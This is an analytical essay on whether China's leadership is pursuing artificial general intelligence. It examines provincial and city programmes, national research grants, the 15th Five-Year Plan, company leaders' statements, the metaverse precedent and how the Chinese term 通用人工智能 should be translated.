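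Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025. As part of this effort, it held a national competition in Wuhu in December 2023 with China's main computing society, and more than 300 teams took part. Winners could get financing and publicity, and some who brought their projects to Anhui could get subsidies worth millions of dollars. Inner Mongolia held a similar contest that month in Ulanqab, which has many data centres. Both contests were about *applying* general AI, and Anhui's subsidies look like an ordinary attempt to attract companies from other provinces.

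Shanghai's programme shows most clearly what local officials include under the term. In April 2025 the city's economic commission published *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), a notice inviting organisations to compete for tasks in "new-generation general AI". The commission named embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence as the focus of general AI. Under embodied intelligence, it asked for robot brains as well as hands, joints, torsos and batteries. Better batteries would help Shanghai's robot makers but would not bring AGI noticeably closer.

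Nine days later, Shanghai's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced a programme nearer to the usual English meaning of AGI. In *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025), they sought research on robots that teach themselves new skills, models that keep improving on their own as their surroundings change, and agents that can plan long tasks. The grants were small. Each of the nine topics could have up to two projects at 500,000 yuan apiece, and the best project in each topic could win another 1 million yuan. Including a side study of how well it was managed, the programme could cost at most 19 million yuan, or about $2.6 million.

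Two notices from Shanghai's economic commission help to test Johnson's view that these programmes carry out an aim of the centre. The later one, which invited projects under AI+, shows how a city responds to instructions from the centre. *关于贯彻落实国家“人工智能+”行动组织开展2025年度上海市“人工智能+”行动项目申报工作的通知* (2025) cites the State Council's opinions by number, follows their structure and adds targets for the end of 2027: at least 10 public platforms for industry, 100 breakthroughs in core technology and 200 model applications. In its April notice on general AI, the commission could cite only the national strategy for "new-generation AI" and a Shanghai regulation.

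The best reply is that Chinese cities often experiment with a policy before the centre commits to it. The city of Beijing also issued its measures so soon after the Politburo meeting that it was very likely responding to it. Both points make it plausible that the centre is at least watching these programmes with interest. But many local experiments never become national policy, and after more than three years the centre has not published a national version of Beijing's measures.

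### National research grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research under the science ministry, matters more to Johnson's case than the cities do, although he does not discuss it. Hannas and colleagues do, and they call its January 2025 funding guide an "AGI Guide", but the foundation does not use the term. Its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects* (2025) calls for AI methods that are "explainable and generalizable", meaning that people can understand how they work and that they work on problems other than the one they were developed for. A program that predicts chemical reactions could be both without being anything like AGI.

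The guide includes topics relevant to AGI research, such as humanlike learning, brain-inspired networks and a new design for general-purpose large models. It also includes rare diseases, structural metals and virtual cells. Hannas and colleagues say that one topic, on simulations with many agents, confirms state backing for the Wuhan social simulator. The foundation's description of that topic covers physical realism and reliable data, and does not mention society, cities or Wuhan.

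A less well-known call from the foundation is better evidence. In October 2024 its life sciences department invited proposals on the computational and neural basis of human thought. According to NSFC's *2024年度国家自然科学基金专项项目指南* (2024), one aim was to help create general AI that can form abstract representations in real and complex situations, make difficult decisions well, and interact with people socially and emotionally. This describes something like a human mind, so a national body has named AGI, or something very close to it, as a research aim and offered money for it.

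Earlier that year, the foundation had also mentioned general AI in its guide for basic research on generative AI, which described large language models as one of the technical routes that might achieve it. The table compares these calls with the two latest rounds of the "generalizable AI" programme, including *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026).

| Call | How it refers to general AI | Planned funding |
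|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, January 2024 | As something large language models might achieve | 3 million yuan |
| Human cognition, October 2024 | As an aim of the research | About 10 million yuan |
| Explainable and generalizable AI, 2025 | Not at all | 48 to 60 million yuan |
| Explainable and generalizable AI, 2026 | Not at all | 22 to 30 million yuan |

The foundation makes many other grants, so this is not a full account of its AI spending, but the two calls that use the term offered a total of about 13 million yuan (less than $2 million). The generalizable AI programme is larger, though its planned funding fell by about half in 2026. Most of that year's topics are scientific or industrial, including fusion reactors, pathology and aircraft engines. One topic closer to AGI is a "world model" that predicts how physical surroundings will change, for use by general-purpose agents that act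 on their own for long periods.

These grants also support Hannas's point that the state is trying several routes. In a November 2024 guide, the foundation asked researchers to avoid blindly competing on computing power. The science ministry was interested in more general systems before ChatGPT was released. A draft guide for its main AI programme, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), asked for basic theory for "more general" AI.

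In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, said that China should explore developing general AI in multiple ways, including embodied intelligence and distributed group intelligence, Hannas and colleagues report. He is the most senior ministry official known to have spoken on the subject. Two years later the drafters of the Five-Year Plan called for exploring development paths for general AI, in a sentence that also mentions embodied and swarm intelligence. The resemblance suggests that the half-sentence on general AI reflected an established view in the science bureaucracy. This is among the best evidence for a central interest in AGI, and it is more direct than anything Johnson infers from Xi's speeches.

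A national AGI effort would most naturally belong in the country's major science and technology programme for AI, whose goals are far more ambitious than those of the foundation's grants. The programme's office says in *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026) that China should lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications, and use AI much more widely in the economy and national defence. The call was open to applicants by mid-June 2026, when NYU Shanghai advertised it to its researchers.

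All six tasks in the call are about AI for science. The largest would fund up to 18 projects to build agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. General AI is not among the programme's stated goals. The abbreviation "AGI4S", presumably "AGI for science", appears once, in the specifications for data storage. Applicants must also raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state, which would be unlikely if the state were funding a moonshot.

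Johnson could reply that the call covers only "public projects" (公开项目), which suggests that the office assigns other work without open competition, and some of that work could be AGI research. Johnson could also argue that an agent able to do most of a scientist's job would be a large step towards AGI, even if the office didn't call it that. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on what the unpublished part of the programme might contain, and the second on where the published part might lead.

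#### Whether funding large models is funding AGI

Johnson counts support for large models as support for AGI. One of his main examples is a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry that called for coordinated development of "general large models and industry-specific large models". He concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But in this context, a general large model (通用大模型) is one that is not made for a particular industry, which includes most chatbots.

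The science foundation's 2024 guide supports Johnson's view better than his own arguments do. If the state's own funding body thinks that large language models may lead to general AI, officials who pay for them must know that they could be helping to bring it about. But a government that only wanted better translation, programming and customer service would pay for the same models. Evidence that officials want AGI itself would have to be spending that makes little sense for any other purpose. BIGAI and the grants on human cognition are the closest examples.

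The evidence on robots has the same problem. Hannas and colleagues list central and local measures on embodied AI from May 2023 to October 2025, including a grading guide from the national standards library whose highest level is AGI. But they concede that embodiment does not lead to AGI automatically and that much of the work may only produce better robots. The Berlin research institute MERICS is more cautious, listing AGI as only a "possible" benefit that policymakers see in embodied AI, after growth and economic and military power. China would want robots even if it were not pursuing AGI, because it has factories to staff and an ageing population.

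### What company leaders want

The heads of China's AI companies are much clearer about AGI than Chinese officials are. Chan has collected their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng says Z.ai's original purpose was to explore what AGI is, not just to make money. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after his hope of a "moonshot" to AGI. Yan Junjie of MiniMax wants to reach AGI with models that combine text, images and sound.

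In a September 2025 speech, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, made the strongest claims about AGI. He defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said that the industry now considers it certain. He expects AGI to be followed by artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people and repeatedly improve itself.

Johnson cites Wu's speech, along with DeepSeek's success, as a sign that the Party and state now regard general intelligence as attainable and necessary. This is the weakest step in his article. Wu was speaking for a company that sells cloud computing, and customers who expect superintelligence have a reason to buy much more of it. Johnson also mentions that the investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI venture. He takes this as a case of private investors following the Party's priorities, but Shanda may just have wanted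 a company like DeepSeek.

The argument behind these examples is a serious one, however. Under what Chinese officials call the "new national system" (新型举国体制), the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. Public and private aims are therefore less clearly divided than in the United States. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang met Yan in early 2026. The government can also stop a technology company whose plans it dislikes, as it did in 2020 when it halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. If the leadership objected to the pursuit of AGI, these founders would presumably have stopped talking about it.

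So the leadership must at least tolerate their aim, and may be pleased with it. But a government can welcome successful companies for their exports, cheap models and prestige without sharing their founders' ultimate ambition. Johnson would need a case in which the state asked or paid a company to build AGI, and he does not give one.

### AI+ and the missing term

Johnson's largest claim is that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" and that its AI+ opinions tied the development of frontier models to the milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The opinions never mention general AI, and their numerical targets are not AGI goals, because they measure how widely people or firms use AI. China could reach a 90% penetration rate in 2030 with models no better than those of 2025 if enough people used them, and it could miss that target even if it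 built AGI in 2029.

Johnson's best reply is that the State Council also supported exploring several technical paths, and that five months after his article the Five-Year Plan named general AI as the goal. He deserves some credit, since he had argued that AGI was moving into national planning when many others saw only applications. But the plan is hard to reconcile with his claim that AGI was already part of national planning. If the State Council had made AGI a national benchmark in August 2025, the plan's undated promise in March 2026 to explore paths to it would have been a retreat.

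Johnson also contradicts himself about whether Chinese policy used the term "general AI" in 2017. He writes that the 2017 AI plan defined new-generation AI to include general AI, and quotes the Chinese term from it. A page or so later, he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using that term. He may have meant only the leaders' speeches and the plan's main goals, which do avoid it. But in that case, general AI was a minor research topic in 2017, not the "core research target" he describes.

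CSET's researchers make a similar mistake. In the Wuhan paper, Hannas and colleagues say that the national government shares the goal of AGI, citing DeepSeek's description of itself and their earlier CSET study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*. That study says the 2017 plan names general AI as a key to dominating world AI and gaining a first-mover advantage. The plan mentions a first-mover advantage, but in AI as a whole.

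The deeper problem is that Johnson counts the term "AGI" as evidence when it appears and treats it as implied when it does not. Johnson holds that Xi presupposed AGI in 2018 and that the State Council did in 2025, though neither mentioned it. By that reasoning, it is hard to imagine a policy on advanced AI that would count against the theory. The consultancy Sinolytics also traces the idea from the 2017 plan to the 2023 Politburo meeting, but its conclusion is more careful. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) finds that AGI has steadily gained ground in policy and business, but that China has not officially made it a national goal.

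A strategy can be spread over many documents, but someone has to coordinate it. The 2017 AI plan assigned that role to a leading group and an office in the science ministry. No published text assigns the same role for AGI, and the bodies involved do not seem to agree on what AGI is. BIGAI describes it as a machine with human cognitive abilities, while Shanghai's economic commission counts robot batteries as part of it.

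Johnson predicted that in the short run the strategy would produce more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The State Council has since called for faster construction of very large computing clusters, in line with his prediction, but it has not published a target for how capable or general China's models should become.

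## The view that Beijing is keeping its options open

Chan and Johnson both think China's leaders have made a decision about AGI, though they disagree about what it is. Other analysts think the leaders are still undecided. In their view, the central government is letting scientists, companies and cities pursue AGI, funding a little of the work, and will settle on a policy when it knows more.

Johanna Costigan argues in DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan that ruling AGI out would be almost as extreme as insisting that it is about to arrive, so a government that does neither is being prudent. Chinese companies and investors may talk about AGI, as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek does, but they know that officials do not want it to become China's only approach to AI.

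In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer offers two possible reasons why Beijing uses the cautious word "explore". Beijing may not be convinced that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI, or it may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a concept that is still contested. If the first reason is right, Beijing should commit once some route clearly works, but if it is the second, better models may not be enough, because experts could still disagree about whether they amount to AGI.

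An example shows why waiting can be sensible. Suppose a national AGI programme would cost 100 billion yuan and its technical approach had a one in four chance of working. The programme would return 300 billion if the approach worked and nothing otherwise, so its average return would be 75 billion, a loss of 25 billion. Suppose the government instead spent 5 billion on small trials, learned after two years whether the approach worked, and funded the programme only if it did. It would then have a one in four chance of gaining 200 billion, which is worth 50 billion on average, or 45 billion after paying for the trials.

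The result assumes that the trials are informative and that delay doesn't reduce the return much. If starting two years late cut the return from 300 billion to 120 billion because another country got there first, waiting would no longer have an advantage over doing nothing. A leadership that is keeping its options open must therefore believe, as Chan says Chinese scientists do, that a country can come second without losing too much.

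### How the centre tries out policies

China has a long record of governing this way. Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist then at Trier University, describes a process that Chinese officials call moving "from point to surface" (由点到面). In the usual sequence, as *Institutionalized trial and error* summarises it, local officials try something new, either to solve a pressing problem or to help their careers, often with the support of a patron higher up. Central leaders then pick promising results as models for other places. They can turn a successful model into national policy and let the rest lapse.

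The centre has a large role even when a policy idea is local. Heilmann (2009) argues in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* that senior leaders set the broad priorities, protect or stop local innovators, and decide which innovations spread. He calls this working under the "shadow of hierarchy", because local officials have considerable freedom but know that their superiors can step in at any time.

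The reform of state-owned companies, where experiments began in 1978, shows the process over more than two decades. Heilmann (2008) explains in *Experimentation under Hierarchy* that powerful interests and ideological objections stood in its way. By the mid-1980s, policymakers understood that they would have to change the companies, the bureaucracy and the welfare system together. They started many trials of such combined reforms, but the trials soon stalled. More trials followed in the 1990s while the state sector's debts kept growing. The rapid growth of private and foreign business eased some of the pressure and gave officials time to learn what reform would cost and whom it would hurt.

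Decisive action came in three rounds, each after a push from outside:

- In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet collapse, the leadership adopted a programme of market-oriented restructuring.
- In 1997 and 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, it reformed state-owned companies and the financial industry.
- In 2001 and 2002, around China's entry into the World Trade Organization, it opened up foreign trade and investment.

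In each round of reform, the leaders could draw on years of trials, including the failures. But when Heilmann wrote in 2009, they still had not agreed on what the state sector should end up looking like. If they could spend decades reforming the state sector without settling that question, a few years of vagueness about AGI would be normal.

Under Xi the order has partly changed. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, find that in industrial innovation the centre first publishes a document to signal its approval. Local governments then write their own policies in line with it and report back on how they worked. This fits 2023, when the Politburo's sentence on general AI came a few weeks before Beijing's city measures and some months before Anhui's competition. The half-sentence of 2026 could be a second such signal.

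However, local AGI programmes do not prove that the centre is running a trial. *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China* (2023), which draws on more than 3,000 local regulations and fieldwork in two cities, concludes that local governments are still expected to innovate under Xi and now face punishment if they do not. A mayor might therefore start an AGI programme mainly to be seen doing something new.

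The centre may also learn the wrong lessons from local experiments. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China* covers 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. According to its abstract, more than 80% took place in economically better-off areas. Local politicians also put in extra resources that could not be matched across the whole country, and the central government did not fully allow for either problem. Beijing and Shanghai, with their top universities and AI companies, would be similarly poor guides to how an AGI programme would work elsewhere.

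A more basic difficulty is that a three-year city programme can show whether subsidised computing attracts start-ups, but not whether AGI is possible or safe. Laboratories, including American ones, will answer those questions, and Beijing could follow their progress without any local trials. Heilmann's work helps explain how China might learn to support AGI research, but explains much less about how the country would decide whether to build AGI.

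### Waiting for risks, and keeping control

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes a similar patience in how China regulates technology. In DigiChina's forum, she points to two methods named in the Five-Year Plan. Under "trigger-based regulation", officials let companies go ahead until concrete risks appear, then step in quickly. Under "sandbox regulation", they allow limited trials of things the law would otherwise block, such as driverless cars on public roads.

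AGI would mostly fall under trigger-based regulation, because a company can train a more general model without waiting for laws to change. Zhang says officials were permissive in the early years of China's internet economy and have taken a similar stance on generative AI. She adds that this approach can lead to sharp swings, such as an earlier crackdown on technology companies that frightened investors.

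This view explains well why China has no AGI law, but less well why it has no AGI goal, since the government often promotes a technology long before it knows the risks. Waiting for a visible problem also makes sense only if the country can recover from the first serious one. The plan's provisions for monitoring and early warning suggest that officials do not intend to rely entirely on reacting after problems occur.

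Concern about control could be another reason for restraint. The Party's first priority is to stay in power. If it made AGI a national goal, thousands of officials and companies would compete to reach it, and the centre would struggle to supervise them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities. A cautious leadership would therefore avoid a national campaign until it had better answers. Costigan comes close to this argument when she says that Beijing has not staked the future on AGI's "safe, functional, and assured emergence".

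Xi's insistence that AI remain "always under human control" fits this view, as does the Qiushi article's warning about an intelligence explosion. Officials are careful even about existing models. The Five-Year Plan says government offices should adopt large models in a safe, steady and orderly way (安全稳妥有序).

But a leadership that worried mainly about losing control would be unlikely to leave AGI to private companies, some of which let anyone download their models. It would more likely put the research in state laboratories, as China did with nuclear weapons, or at least regulate AGI by name. Restraint at home would also not protect the Party from an AGI built in the United States. Wanting control is a plausible reason not to start a mass campaign, but not a good reason to put off every decision about AGI.

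### The metaverse precedent

In August 2025, Trivium China forecast that Beijing might yet follow a global trend and adopt an AGI policy. Trivium added that if the United States was "loud and proud" in pursuing AGI, China would not want to be caught unprepared. Its example of such a trend was the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds that Mark Zuckerberg promoted when he renamed Facebook as Meta in October 2021.

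Metaverse policy followed the pattern of local governments acting before the central government. At the end of 2022, Wuhan issued a plan for 2022 to 2025 with more than 50 typical uses, according to China Daily's *Wuhan issues top 10 application scenarios for industrial metaverse* (2023). In September 2023, the industry ministry and four other central bodies, including the education and culture ministries, published a three-year national plan. According to a report on the news site Huanqiu, they defined the metaverse as an immersive space joining the digital and physical worlds, and expected it to speed up manufacturing upgrades.

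Local governments then put the national plan into practice. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) cited it when inviting projects such as digital copies of production lines and virtual spaces for practising assembly.

The State Council still mentioned the metaverse in its AI+ opinions of August 2025, as a setting for new kinds of consumption. But the word does not appear in the Five-Year Plan's chapters on new industries, frontier science or digital China. The central government seems to have gradually dropped the idea without announcing it.

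The half-sentence on general AI appeared about seven months after Trivium's forecast, so the forecast looks partly right, though half a sentence is not an AGI policy. The plan's drafters can respond quickly to a trend. Schaefer notes that they included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months earlier. The metaverse also got a national plan less than two years after Facebook changed its name. General AI has attracted far more attention since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet it still had no national plan in December 2026, which suggests that officials do not simply follow fashion.

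The metaverse also counts against Schaefer's suggestion that Beijing avoids contested concepts. It was among the most contested concepts in 2023, yet five central bodies issued a plan for it that appears to meet at least four of the five tests for a central policy. Perhaps they were willing to do so because little was at stake. A failed metaverse plan would embarrass a few officials, whereas an AGI plan could divert scarce chips and researchers from other work and might persuade Washington to restrict chip sales further.

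### How the Five-Year Plan treats other uncertain technologies

Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, and quantum computers still cannot do most of what their supporters hope. If uncertainty alone made the central government hold back, its language on these technologies should be as vague as its language on AGI. The table compares the passages in the official Chinese text of the National People's Congress's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026).

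| Technology | Listed as a future industry? | What the plan calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum technology | Yes | A quantum communication network linking space and ground; fault-tolerant universal quantum computers; larger special-purpose ones |
| Nuclear fusion | Yes | Advances in tritium fuel, lasers and superconducting magnets; experiments with burning plasma; tests of several technical routes |
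| Brain-computer interfaces | Yes | New electrodes, chips and decoding algorithms; use in treating brain disease, rehabilitation and health monitoring |
| General AI | No | Exploring development paths |

A fault-tolerant quantum computer keeps working correctly despite errors in its parts, and a burning plasma gets most of its heat from its own fusion reactions. China's physicists may not achieve either by 2030, but they would know if they had succeeded. The plan's drafters also asked fusion researchers to test several technical routes, so doubt about which would work did not stop them from setting a concrete task. This counts against Schaefer's suggestion that Beijing is vague about AGI because it is unsure about scaling.

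Her point about the contested concept is stronger here, since no experiment would settle whether a machine was AGI. But officials could have set intermediate targets, as the industry ministry did in its 2023 competition. MIIT's call for entries, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), sets 2025 goals in all four fields. Humanoid robots were to run at 9 kilometres an hour or more, and brain implants were to work stably for at least five years. Under general AI, the ministry asked for computing clusters of at least 1,024 chips, a trillion-parameter model for several kinds of data, and a language model that did well on more than 30 benchmarks with few or no examples to learn from.

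The last of these is a rough measure of generality. The Five-Year Plan's drafters could have included something like it but did not, though a national plan naturally has less technical detail than a competition notice.

Since the competition, all of its four fields except general AI have received national documents of their own. The metaverse got a national plan in September 2023, the industry ministry issued guidance on humanoid robots later that year, and seven central bodies issued opinions on brain-computer interfaces in 2025. The centre is evidently willing to plan for technologies that may disappoint, so its caution about AGI must have a more specific cause, such as the lack of an agreed definition, the higher stakes or a lack of interest.

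#### Brain-inspired general intelligence

The plan's item on brain science complicates the comparison. Most of it is about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, but it ends with a call to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统), in EUCLERA's translation. "Build" is much firmer than "explore", and a general intelligence modelled on the brain sounds a lot like AGI.

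If the drafters meant AGI, the central government has committed itself further than Costigan and Schaefer suggest, at least on one route to AGI. But the line has no date or definition, and it may refer to a more modest computing system with some brain-like features. Its place at the end of a list about brain research makes the modest reading more likely. The plan's separate item on AI calls for chips, software, new model architectures, more explainable algorithms and safety research, without naming AGI. All of these would be useful whether or not China later decided to build AGI, as one would expect if the government were hedging.

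### What would count against this view

The view's main weakness is that it can explain almost anything. Analysts who hold it can read silence as waiting, a vague half-sentence as hedging, and a future AGI plan as a sign that Beijing has finally decided. Heilmann recognises a version of this problem when he says that nobody can observe policy learning while it is happening, and that analysts infer it later from changes in debate and policy. At the time, they can observe the experiments themselves, such as pilot projects, model sites and trial regulations.

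A secret national programme that had already absorbed much of China's best computing power would contradict this view, as would an order for state institutes to stop working on AGI, because either would mean the leadership had made its choice. If the view is right, someone in the central government should also be collecting evidence for the eventual decision, since a government that was waiting to decide would look at the results of its trials.

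There is little evidence for that last point. No central body is known to have made the AGI programmes in Beijing, Anhui or Shanghai into national pilots, published an assessment of them or set a date for a review. Anhui's three-year plan ended in 2025, which would have been a natural time to draw lessons. The industry ministry's competition comes closest to a proper trial. Shortlisted teams had up to two years to finish, after which outside experts would test the results and the ministry would choose no more than three winners for each task. But those tests could show only whether China had better chips, data and models, not whether the leadership should pursue AGI.

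Under the Five-Year Plan, a decision on AGI could appear in several places before 2030. The drafters promise to adjust the list of future industries as circumstances change, to draw up a national list of critical and emerging technologies, and to prepare major science projects for 2035. They also want new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus projects" (非共识项目), meaning research on which experts disagree, and AGI would fit that description well.

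If AGI appears in one of these places after a technical breakthrough or an outside shock, Costigan and Schaefer will have good reason to say that Beijing had been waiting. The answer is unlikely to come soon, since state companies went through about fourteen years of trials before the first major round of reform. But if officials revise the lists several times and leave AGI out each time, it will become hard to tell whether the leadership is undecided or, as Chan describes, does not much want AGI.

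## Whether the Chinese term in official texts means AGI

The disagreement between Chan, Johnson and the analysts who think Beijing is undecided is partly about translation. If 通用人工智能 means only general-purpose AI in official texts, the Politburo in 2023 and the Five-Year Plan in 2026 may not have mentioned human-level AI. That would strengthen Chan's view and remove much of Johnson's documentary evidence. If the term means AGI, Chan has to explain why two central policy texts mention it, although Johnson still could not point to a target, a budget or a responsible body.

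The translation also matters for Costigan's view that Beijing has acknowledged AGI as worth pursuing. In the DigiChina forum on the Five-Year Plan, she translates the term as "general-purpose" AI because she thinks it refers to a tool's range of uses, not to humanlike intelligence. But if that is what the drafters meant, they did not acknowledge AGI. In the same forum, Triolo translates the term as "artificial general intelligence".

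### What the words can mean

In the Chinese term 通用人工智能, 通用 means "general" or "universal" (its second character means "use"), 人工 means "artificial" and 智能 means "intelligence". The English phrase "artificial general intelligence" uses "general" to describe the intelligence, but the Chinese term puts 通用 before the whole expression for AI, so "general AI" or "general-purpose AI" is the more natural literal translation.

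The term's history, however, suggests that it means AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo, *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET explained that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". The Chinese word order therefore doesn't imply a more modest idea.

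But some people use the term more loosely than its inventor did. Chinese writers on the European Union's AI Act, for example, often use 通用人工智能 for the law's "general-purpose AI", a category that includes models already on sale.

There are three main readings of the term in Chinese policy:

| Reading | What counts as general AI | Did it exist in April 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| General as opposed to specialised | A system that can do many kinds of task, however well | Yes, in an early form |
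| Large models | ChatGPT and similar systems | Yes |
| Human-level | A system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks | No |

A chess program is specialised under any of these readings. The ChatGPT of 2023 could write an essay and find a bug in a program, so it was general in the two weaker senses, but far from matching people at everything. A city that promised to support "general AI" that year could have meant cheap computing for chatbot companies or help in building a machine with human abilities.

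Chinese scholars recognise the ambiguity too. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, Yan Hongxiu (2024) writes that AI may be called general either to contrast it with AI confined to one field or to express its likeness to human intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, Liu Yongmou (2024) finds that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of general AI, and urges policymakers to examine the competing accounts carefully.

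### Two newspaper definitions from 2023

The Politburo mentioned general AI in April 2023 without defining it, but two official newspapers defined the term in articles about the Politburo's statement.

The Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published an explainer whose title repeated the Politburo's call to take general AI seriously. The newspaper's definition, which Chan quotes in full, distinguished general AI from specialised AI, which uses particular algorithms for particular tasks. It said general AI could take in and combine text, images and speech, and draw on what it had learned to solve new problems creatively.

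Chan cites this as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. The contrast with specialised AI supports that reading, but the same passage also calls general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能) and compares its ability to generalise with a person's. The newspaper illustrates that ability with two Chinese idioms about learning many things from one example.

"Strong AI" implies much more than "general-purpose AI". The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the idea that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, and many people now use it for human-level AI. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing and warns that it might have an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. Gao Wen, the expert who lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI, co-wrote the paper, so at least one scientist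 who has advised the leadership directly uses "strong AI" in the demanding sense.

Other Chinese experts distinguish "general" from "strong" AI. In *新一代人工智能十问*, Li Deyi of the Academy of Military Sciences lists as an open question whether general intelligence must also be strong. Li thinks a general AI could go on to develop superhuman abilities in one or more fields, which implies that it could be general before it had them.

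The People's Daily example also describes something much closer to the products of the time than to a human mind. A generous description of GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced in March 2023 and which could work with images as well as text, could have used much the same words. The newspaper compared the system with people in how it generalises, but did not require it to match them at every task.

The explainer is therefore weaker evidence for Chan's reading than he suggests. Its writers seem to have meant a versatile system that reasons somewhat like a person, without deciding how capable it had to be. Chan is right that this falls short of AGI as Americans usually understand it, but "general-purpose AI" leaves out the newspaper's comparison with humans.

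The other definition comes from Economic Daily, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policies. Heide translates it as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". The chatbots of 2023 did not fully meet this definition. ChatGPT was fairly universal and perhaps creative, but it had little autonomy because it only responded to questions. But the definition sets no level of performance, so it has become easier to meet as AI has improved. The agents that Chinese users rushed to try in 2026 can carry out a series of tasks on a computer, and they arguably have all four qualities without being AGI.

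The Party or the state controls both newspapers, so their explanations are better evidence than a foreign translator's guess. But these explanations do not bind any ministry, and the writers may have had to infer what the Politburo meant.

English-language reports made the term sound more definite. Jiang and Feng's South China Morning Post article *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" for the Politburo's phrase. In June 2023 the same newspaper reported that People's Daily wanted to unleash the potential of "artificial general intelligence". Nurmamat's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* listed the expected benefits as being in office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology. AI far short of human level was already useful in all four fields.

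### How scientists and the army use the term

Hannas and Chang consider the translation question settled. They say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. *从基础智能到通用智能* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper in a leading Chinese automation journal, does this. It also discusses general AI as a future development, separately from generative AI, which already exists.

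Some scientists define the term very strictly. In *通用人工智能的现实困境*, Liu Wei (2024) lists three generally accepted features of general AI: it can perform unlimited tasks, chooses its own tasks and has its own values. Zhu Songchun defines it similarly, so the strict definition is not his alone.

National bodies have also supported institutions that use the term in their names. A brochure from Zhu's institute, *迈向通用人工智能*, records that the institute set up a national key laboratory for "cross-media general AI" with Peking University in 2023, with Zhu as director. The same year, Zhu started a programme to train general AI researchers with the Ministry of Education's support. In both cases, officials backed a scientist whose public definition of general AI is close to AGI. This is good evidence that the stronger meaning is familiar inside the government, though officials can approve a laboratory without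 adopting its director's definitions.

Official newspapers have also used the stronger meaning. Irene and Westgarth mention a 2019 opinion article in Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors, about criminal responsibility for "AGI robots", an issue that would hardly arise for a translation program.

In January 2025, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong and Hu, who teach at the National Defense University, the army's highest academic institution. An editor's note defines AGI as a higher level of intelligence than AI, on a par with that of humans. The Chinese term appears once, with "AGI" beside it, and the article uses the English letters from then on. In the notes to an English version published on the forum LessWrong, the translator argues that this choice signals AGI in the transformative sense.

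But Rong and Hu do not use the term only in that sense. Early on they describe large models as foreshadowing a future AGI, and later they call large language models "a representative form of AGI". They also treat a war-game experiment in which large models launched nuclear attacks as evidence about AGI. An editor's afterword treats progress from weak to strong AI and from specialised to general AI as two separate developments. The army's article therefore contains all three readings of the term.

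Hannas and Chang may well be right that Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably, but the main difficulty with their argument is that "AGI" is itself a loose term. For example, ChatGPT already fitted China Daily's 2024 explanation of AGI. Even if an official text included "AGI" in brackets, it would still be unclear how capable the system had to be.

### How companies and local governments use it

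Chinese company leaders are often clearer than official texts about what they mean. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, for example, defined AGI in terms of human-level ability. Wu and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also use the English abbreviation "AGI" when speaking Chinese. Chinese policy documents generally avoid foreign abbreviations, so their drafters would probably write 通用人工智能 whether they meant AGI or general-purpose AI.

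The company statements are still a poor guide to what the term means in official texts. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* notes that many companies have no agreed definition and that executives' remarks often reflect only their own views. It also reproduces Zhu's complaint from March 2026 that most company people who talk about AGI use the term for fundraising. Zhu described his own work as raising a digital child, Tongtong, who began in a small room with some toys on a desk and later moved on to a three-bedroom flat, a kindergarten and a simulated town.

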